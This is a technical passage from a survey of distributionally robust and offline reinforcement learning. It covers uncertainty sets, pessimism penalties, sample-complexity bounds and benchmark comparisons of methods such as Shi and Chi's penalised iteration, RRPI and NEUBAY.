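where m = k/(k − 1), c = (1 + k(k − 1)δ)^(1/k), and η plays a role similar to that of λ.

The fastest updates are averages that track the expectation in this formula and a second expectation used in its derivative. The learner uses these averages to move η uphill at medium speed. The Q-values change most slowly, so η and the averages nearly settle for the current Q-values before those values change much. Liang and colleagues prove that the system converges to the robust solution, but they give no rate.

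The theorem does not cover relative entropy, because m becomes infinite as k approaches 1. At k = 1.1, the learner already has to average eleventh powers of the shortfall η − V, and a few bad outcomes dominate that average. For a KL ball, one could apply the same design to the usual dual formula, updating averages of exp(−V/λ) and V exp(−V/λ) quickly and searching over λ more slowly, but the numerical problems of small λ would return.

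Liang and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where a robot walks to a goal beside water while wind pushes it in random directions. They trained it for three million steps with a wind probability of 0.5 and tested it with probabilities up to 0.9. Policies with larger radii stayed further from the water and took longer to reach the goal. A radius of 1.0 was best for wind probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and 1.5 was best at 0.9. The method converged about as fast as a model-based one and much faster than Liu and coauthors' algorithm.

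The robust policies also beat ordinary Q-learning at the training wind probability of 0.5. No policy can beat the true optimum for the nominal model, so either ordinary Q-learning had not fully converged or the reported returns differ from the discounted objective. Part of the measured advantage may therefore not come from robustness.

### Replacing the logarithm by a mean and a variance

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, avoid both the logarithm and the search for a multiplier by using the earlier small-radius approximation, which is the mean of the next value minus √(2δ) times its standard deviation. The learner computes the standard deviation from running averages of the next value and its square. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of each mean. The running averages change faster than the Q-values.

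The Q-values converge at the usual 1/√n rate to the solution of the approximate equation. If every state has a unique best action, their errors are also normally distributed in the limit, which would allow confidence intervals. Wang and Zhang credit Yang and coauthors (2023) with the first convergence rate for a method that can use one sample per update, but that rate was slower. Wang and Zhang's own method still needs a simulator that returns a next state for every state and action in each round, and they leave the single-trajectory case open.

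The theory requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) < 1, so δ must be below 0.0062 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.00005 at γ = 0.99. Under this condition, the approximate Q-values differ from the exact robust ones by at most γδ/(1 − γ) times the spread of the approximate Q-values. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.006, this bound is about 5% of the spread.

Wang and Zhang consider the condition conservative. In an inventory problem, the approximation error grew roughly in proportion to δ up to δ = 0.5. With γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, just outside the condition, the learning error fell at almost exactly the predicted rate. In 1,000 runs, a region meant to contain 95% of the estimates contained 92.8%.

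But the approximation can fail badly at such radii when a good outcome is rare. Suppose an action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At δ = 0.1, the exact worst-case expectation is about 0.01. The approximation gives 1 − 0.447 × 3 = −0.34, which is worse than the worst possible outcome. A planner using it would prefer a certain 0 to this action, even though the action never yields less than 0.

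### Function approximation

When there are too many states for a table, the learner can represent the Q-values with a neural network. Liang and colleagues adapted their algorithm in this way by adding a second network, for η, to the standard deep Q-network. They tested it on simulations of balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. When they made some actions random or weakened the engines, the performance of ordinary deep Q-learning dropped sharply, while the robust version performed about as well as earlier robust methods.

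The deep version drops the fastest of the three running averages, so η may not reach its best value. Since every η gives a lower bound on the worst-case expectation, a suboptimal η makes the target too low and the policy more cautious than the radius implies. This downward error opposes the upward bias from small samples, but the two may not cancel. The convergence theorem applies only to the tabular version.

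A more structured approach is to assume that every transition distribution is a weighted average of known component distributions. In *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the adversary changes the weights, subject to a limit on their relative entropy, and leaves the components alone. The earlier factor model did the opposite. The dual formula keeps its shape, with component i taking the place of a successor state:

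max over λ of { −λ log Σ θ_i exp(−φ_i/λ) − λδ },

where θ_i is the nominal weight of component i and φ_i is the expected next value under that component. The learner then has to estimate only as many weights as there are components, however many states there are.

This set is smaller than a KL ball of the same radius around the next-state distribution. Mixing cannot increase relative entropy, so every model in the set also lies in the ball, but the ball contains many models that no change of weights can produce. The resulting policy is less pessimistic, but it relies on the components being exactly right. If the weights are estimated from data, the logarithm still contains an estimated expectation, so the bias remains, but it now depends on the error in the weights rather than on how often each successor state appears in the sample.

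## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the planner has only a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records or a factory's maintenance log. Unlike a learner with a simulator, it cannot draw more samples where its estimates are poor. The behaviour policy, the rule used to choose actions during data collection, determines which actions appear often, rarely or never.

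### How thin data mislead a planner

Suppose the factory has run one mode a thousand times, with a breakdown rate of 0.3, and has also tried 20 experimental modes twice each. Every mode earns 10 per run, and each experimental mode has a true breakdown rate of 0.5. Each experimental mode has a 25% chance of completing both trials without a breakdown, so there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the 20 does. A planner who trusts the observed frequencies gives such a mode a value of 100 and switches to it. Its true value is 69.0, compared with 78.7 for the familiar mode.

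This is the optimizer's curse again, made worse by the unequal amounts of data. An online learner would soon discover the mistake by trying the mode and seeing it fail. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that optimism about uncertain actions is useful online because it leads the learner to collect data on them, but offline it only leads the learner to choose poorly supported actions with confidence.

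Under pessimism, the planner instead computes a lower bound on the value of each policy and chooses the policy with the highest bound. In the example, the likelihood region at 95% confidence allows a breakdown probability of up to 0.62 for a mode with two runs and no breakdowns, and up to 0.33 for the familiar mode. The lower bounds on value are 64.3 and 77.2, so the planner stays with the familiar mode.

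A short argument shows why this works. Let v(π) be the true value of a policy and L(π) a lower bound on it, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest L. For any other policy π\*,

v(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π\*), so v(π\*) − v(π̂) ≤ v(π\*) − L(π\*).

The loss relative to π\* is therefore at most the amount by which the bound understates the value of π\*, however loose the bound is for other policies. A planner who maximises an ordinary estimate has no such guarantee, because badly overestimating the value of a single poor policy can lead the planner to choose it.

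### Balls and penalties

A ball whose radius shrinks as visits increase protects against sampling error, while a ball of fixed radius protects against changes in the environment.

The planner can also leave the model alone and subtract a penalty b(s, a) from the estimated value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_p[v] − b(s, a).

The penalty usually grows with the uncertainty of the estimate at that state and action. Any ball is equivalent to such a penalty, with b equal to γ times the gap between the nominal and the worst-case expectation. As noted earlier, a KL ball of radius 1.92/n lowers the expectation about as far as the lower end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. Some penalties don't correspond to any ball, because a penalty can lower the value of an action below anything that a transition model could produce. This helps when the data do not include the bad outcome.

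### When a shrinking ball gives a valid bound

If the ball at every state and action contains the true next-state distribution and the planner does not overestimate the rewards, the robust value of every policy is at most its true value. The robust value is therefore the lower bound L needed in the argument above.

Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build such a set from total variation balls of radius

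min{ 1, √( S log(SA/η) / (8 n(s, a)) ) },

where n(s, a) is the number of visits, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and η is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 states, 10 actions and η = 0.05, a state-action pair with fewer than 124 visits gets a radius of 1, so its ball contains every distribution. A radius of 0.1 takes about 12,400 visits. For an error of at most ε, the dataset has to grow like

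S² C / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where C measures how well the data cover a good policy.

Wang and Zou consider this set too cautious, because a valid bound for one value function does not require the ball to contain the whole true distribution. They switch to a chi-square ball with radius

48 log( 4SAN / ((1 − γ)η) ) / n(s, a),

where N is the total number of records. The requirement falls to S C / ((1 − γ)³ ε²), which matches a lower bound by Rashidinejad and coauthors. Wang and Zou describe the new set as a subset of the old one, but with the published constants this typically takes about 300 states or more.

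The chi-square ball may exclude the true distribution, so its robust value can be higher than the true value. The proof shows that the excess is small once N exceeds the order of

1 / ((1 − γ) S C μ_min²),

where μ_min is the probability of the rarest state-action pair that the data-collection process can produce. If that pair supplies one record in 10,000, SC is 1,000 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is about 10 million records, even if no sensible policy would ever use the pair.

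Wang and Zou tested the chi-square method on a random problem with 30 states and 20 actions, and on a small grid where an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. In the harder version of each test, half the records came from the optimal action and half from one randomly chosen action. The robust planner and a planner with an explicit penalty needed similar amounts of data. Ordinary planning needed much more data and sometimes settled on a suboptimal policy.

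### Outcomes and actions missing from the data

Wang and Zou remark that relative entropy could replace total variation in their first construction. This does not work for a KL ball centred on the observed frequencies, because the ball excludes the true distribution whenever a possible successor state is missing from the data.

Suppose an action has led to a good state, worth 10, in all ten recorded trials, but might also lead to a bad state, worth 0.

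| Set | Highest probability of the bad state | Worst-case expectation |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball around the frequencies, any radius | 0 | 10.0 |
| Likelihood region at 95% confidence | 0.175 | 8.3 |
| Exact one-sided 95% limit | 0.259 | 7.4 |
| KL ball of radius 0.192 after smoothing | 0.298 | 7.0 |

The likelihood region reverses the arguments of the divergence. Its radius is 1.92/10 = 0.192, which bounds the probability of a bad outcome at 1 − exp(−0.192), or about 0.175. This bound relies on a large-sample approximation and is itself too optimistic. If the true probability were 0.18, just outside the region, ten good outcomes in a row would still occur 14% of the time. At the exact limit of 0.259, they would occur 5% of the time.

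How much a missing outcome matters depends on the planner's aim. An outcome with probability above 3/n has about a 95% chance or more of appearing in n trials. Missing an outcome therefore makes a planner who cares only about the nominal environment overestimate the expectation by at most about 3/n times the spread of the values. When n is large, this error is much smaller than ordinary sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. This explains how Wang and Zou's chi-square ball can have a good guarantee even though it also excludes unobserved outcomes.

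As with a simulator, an outcome missing from the data causes a much larger error when the planner uses a KL ball of fixed radius than when it uses the ordinary expectation. Suppose an outcome with probability 0.003 and value 0 never appears in 1,000 trials, and every other outcome has value 10. The ordinary expectation is then too high by 0.03, but the robust expectation at a radius of 0.1 is too high by 0.52.

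Each repair has a weakness. The reverse set lets the adversary move probability to the worst state on the planner's list, even if the action cannot physically reach it, so the planner should first delete impossible transitions. Smoothing, which Nilim and El Ghaoui derive from a prior distribution, is sensitive to the number of states. In the table, it adds one fictitious observation of each outcome. With 100 possible successors and ten observations, all of the same state, this rule would give the observed state a probability of only 10%. Adding 0.01 of an observation per state would give it 91%.

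If an action never appears in the data, there are no observed frequencies on which to centre its uncertainty set, so the result depends on what the program assigns to it instead. Wang and Zou set the reward of such an action to zero and assume that the system stays in the same state forever. Since their rewards lie between 0 and 1, this gives the action the lowest possible value. They break ties in favour of actions that appear in the data. If rewards can be negative, zero may exceed the value of other actions, so the planner has to use the lowest possible total reward instead. This rule prevents the planner from relying on a guess, but the planner will never find the best action if the dataset does not contain it.

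### Coverage

Theorems on offline learning need a condition on the data, because no method can evaluate a policy that goes where there are no records. Older results required records of every state and action. The argument for pessimism suggests that covering one good policy π\* should be enough. Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time that π\* spends at a state-action pair, and μ(s, a) the probability that a record comes from that pair. The coefficient that Wang and Zou use is

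C = max over s and a of min{ d(s, a), 1/S } / μ(s, a).

In a problem with 100 states, if π\* spends 0.5% of its time at a pair that makes up 0.1% of the records, C is at least 5. If π\* uses a pair that never appears in the records, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to π\*, though it may still give one relative to a slightly worse policy that the data cover. If every pair has the same number of records, C is at most A, so SC is at most SA, the factor in the bounds for simulators.

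When the planner also wants protection against a changed environment, the data must cover more, because the adversary can send a policy to states that it rarely visits under the nominal model. Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, therefore let d vary over all models in the ball and take the largest ratio, denoted C_rob here. C_rob may not be small even when the data come from the optimal robust policy. A KL ball of radius 0.1 can raise a transition probability from 0.001 to about 0.037, so a rarely visited state may appear in those data 37 times less often than it would under the worst-case model. The cap at 1/S limits how much this can raise C_rob.

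A KL adversary cannot add transitions that are impossible in the nominal environment, so C_rob is finite whenever the data cover every state-action pair that the policy can reach in that environment. With total variation balls, the data may also have to cover states that the policy would never visit in the nominal environment.

### Shi and Chi's penalised robust iteration

Shi and Chi combine a KL ball of fixed radius with a penalty for thin data. The method has four steps:

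1. Estimate the nominal model from the observed frequencies. In the version with a finite horizon, first thin the dataset so that the remaining transitions behave like independent draws.
2. At each state and action, compute the worst-case expectation over the KL ball with the usual search over λ.
3. Subtract the penalty b(s, a), and replace any negative result by zero.
4. Take the maximum over actions, and repeat until the values settle.

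Apart from constants and logarithms, the penalty in the discounted version is

b(s, a) = 1/((1 − γ)δ) × √( 1 / (p̂_min(s, a) n(s, a)) ),

where p̂_min(s, a) is the smallest positive frequency among the observed successors. The penalty never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, and a pair without data receives this maximum.

The penalty formula follows from the error in the dual. The optimal λ is at most the spread of the values divided by δ, or 1/((1 − γ)δ). The error in the logarithm is roughly the relative error of the frequencies, which is largest for the rarest successor, at about 1/√(p_min n). The penalty is the product of this error and the bound on λ.

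The penalty handles the case in which the ball failed. After ten good outcomes, p̂_min is 1. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 32, so the cap of 10 applies and the action loses its whole value. But the penalty is also very large when the data are adequate. In the running example, the bad state has probability 0.1, and the penalty is still 10 after 1,000 observations, although the standard error of the robust expectation is only about 0.15. After 100,000 observations, the penalty is 1 and the standard error is about 0.015. A practical version would need a much smaller coefficient than the one in the theorem.

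For an ε-optimal robust policy, the number of records is at most of order

S C_rob / ( p_min (1 − γ)⁴ δ² ε² ).

The p_min in this bound is taken only over transitions that the optimal robust policy can use. (The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues lists δ instead of δ².) The bound applies only above a minimum dataset size, which Wang and Zou give as H/(μ_min p_min) for a horizon of H periods. A dataset that large probably contains even the rarest successor of the rarest recorded pair, so the size requirement largely removes the problem of unseen outcomes.

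Shi and Chi also prove that some problems need at least of order S C_rob / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) records when δ is below about 1 − γ, and S C_rob / (p_min (1 − γ)² ε²) when δ is close to log(1/p_min). In the second range, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of (1 − γ)⁻², apart from logarithms, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The gap is much larger at small radii. For γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the ratio is 4 × 10⁸, mostly because the upper bound grows without limit as δ falls. "Near-optimal" in the paper's title is therefore a fair description only for large radii, and only if one ignores the gap's dependence on the horizon.

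Shi and Chi tested the method on the gambler's problem, in which a player bets on coin flips and tries to reach a target balance before going broke. With few samples, the method came closer to the optimal robust policy than robust value iteration without the penalty did.

### Pessimism about the estimate and the environment

In *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had already studied how to learn a robust policy from historical data. With n records, the robust value of their policy is within order 1/√n of the best possible, and the policy outperformed non-robust methods in simulations. Their guarantee requires data on every state and action, a condition that Shi and Chi's penalty relaxes.

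The general principle has the name double pessimism, from Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The planner first forms a set 𝒞 of nominal models that fit the data, then places an uncertainty set 𝒰(p) around each of them, and solves

max over π, min over p in 𝒞, min over q in 𝒰(p), of the value of π under q.

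In the example with ten good outcomes, let 𝒞 be the likelihood region and 𝒰(p) a KL ball of radius 0.1. Minimising over 𝒞 raises the probability of the bad state to 0.175, and minimising over 𝒰(p) then raises it to 0.363. The worst-case expectation is 6.4, compared with 8.3 for the likelihood region alone and 10 for the KL ball alone.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the method needs only robust partial coverage, meaning data that cover the optimal robust policy under the nominal model and the perturbed models around it. Their result allows general function approximation, as long as the model estimates meet certain accuracy conditions, and they extend it to games with several players. However, Wang and Zou include the method among those for which finding the policy can be NP-hard. Shi and Chi's penalty avoids the outer set 𝒞, so each update takes about as much computation as in ordinary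 robust value iteration.

### Linear function approximation

When there are too many states to list in a table, the data will almost never contain enough visits to each state, so the planner has to generalise between states. The usual assumption is that every next-state distribution is a weighted average of d unknown component distributions, with known weights φ_i(s, a). The adversary then distorts the components, as in the factor model, and dynamic programming still works.

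For a relative-entropy set, the learner needs the expectation of exp(−V/λ) under each component. Under the assumption, the expectation at any state and action is linear in the weights, so the learner can estimate all d component expectations by regressing the observed exp(−V(s′)/λ) on the weights, whatever the number of states. The exact expectations are positive, but a regression on limited data can return a negative estimate, which has no logarithm. The learner then has to raise any estimate below some positive threshold to that threshold, and at small λ the result can depend heavily on the threshold.

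*Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Ma, Liang and Blanchet, 2022) gives one algorithm for data that explore the whole problem and another for data that cover only the optimal policy. With N recorded trajectories, the error bound is of order √(d/N) in the first case and d√(d/N) in the second. At d = 10, the second bound is ten times larger, so reaching the same error bound takes a hundred times as many trajectories. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) improves on earlier bounds by at least a factor of d, but for total variation sets.

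*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) replaces the ball with a penalty on divergence, as in the soft robust problem, and adds a second penalty for sparse data. With relative entropy and a fixed weight on the divergence penalty, the learner no longer has to search for λ at every update. *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that function approximation is probably harder in the robust problem than in ordinary offline learning. One reason is that the worst case is nonlinear in the nominal model, so an unbiased regression does not give an unbiased estimate of the robust value.

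### Learned models of robots

Methods for continuous control usually train several neural networks on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a sign that data are scarce. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MOPO measures uncertainty by the largest covariance matrix that any network predicts. This measure also grows with randomness in the system itself, so MOPO can penalise an action whose outcome is noisy but well understood. MOReL (2020) sends the system to a permanent low-reward state wherever the networks disagree too much. RAMBO (2022) instead trains the model adversarially to lower the policy's value while still fitting the data.

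*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) returns to an explicit worst case. Its uncertainty set consists of the trained networks, and each update uses the network that predicts the lowest value at that state and action. The method, RRPI, uses relative entropy to keep each new policy close to the previous one, not to limit the adversary.

Lin and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The next table shows averages of the scores they report for six half-cheetah and six hopper datasets. CQL is an older method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. PMDB optimises a low percentile over plausible models instead of the minimum.

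| Method | Average score, 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| MOReL | 65.6 |
| CQL | 71.0 |
| RAMBO | 75.3 |
| RRPI | 87.6 |
| PMDB | 89.0 |

RRPI clearly beats the older methods here, and it has the best score of the eight methods tested on four of the 12 datasets. It does not beat PMDB on average, so a planner may gain little by using the strict minimum instead of a low percentile.

An ensemble does not solve the problem of unseen outcomes. Where the data contain few visits, networks with different starting weights tend to extrapolate differently, so the minimum of their estimates is low. But if an action has many recorded trials and a rare failure appears in none of them, all the estimates are likely to leave out that failure, and even the lowest will be too high.

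### Excessive caution

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that researchers apply pessimism too widely, out of habit. Their simplest example has two slot machines. All the data come from one, which pays out with probability 0.5. A planner with a large enough penalty plays that machine for all 100 rounds, however good the other one is.

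Ni and colleagues instead maximise the average value over plausible models and let the policy depend on everything it has observed since deployment. In the example, this policy tries the unfamiliar machine briefly and keeps whichever seems better. The trial loses a little reward if the unfamiliar machine is worse, but the policy gains a lot if that machine is much better.

For robots, their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks and lets the policy practise in one of them at a time, for up to several hundred steps. It stops a simulated run when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data, so it still limits its reliance on the model. On each group of tasks, Ni and colleagues compare its average score with that of the best pessimistic competitor:

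| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two comparisons include only model-based competitors. NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven of 33 datasets, but it was behind in every group. It did best where theory suggests pessimism should struggle. It was among the best methods on five of 11 datasets from poor behaviour policies and five of seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only three of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

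Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY itself, proportional to the disagreement between the networks:

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

These averages support the criticism of strong penalties. The evidence against mild ones is weaker, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings to suit the version without a penalty. The effect of penalties also varied widely between datasets. On medium-quality hopper data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while heavy penalties significantly lowered the score on six of eight low-quality datasets.

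NEUBAY's ability to adapt after deployment explains only part of its performance. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL.

One reply to the charge is that pessimism need not be as strong as in the early constructions. Wang and Zou's smaller ball achieves the best possible rate for large datasets, so in the hardest problems its caution worsens performance by at most a constant and logarithmic factor. But a rate for the hardest problems is weak evidence about typical ones, and it compares the policy only with policies that the data cover. It therefore doesn't apply to the slot-machine example, where there are no data on the better machine.

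Both approaches also have settings that are hard to choose from recorded data alone. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice in offline benchmarks. A hospital or factory that has only its records cannot do this. The published scores therefore reflect well-chosen settings for each method, and a planner who has to guess the strength of the penalty may do considerably worse.

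Exploring after deployment also requires that mistakes be recoverable. The factory can try an unfamiliar mode for an afternoon if a breakdown only stops output for one period, but not if it destroys the machine.
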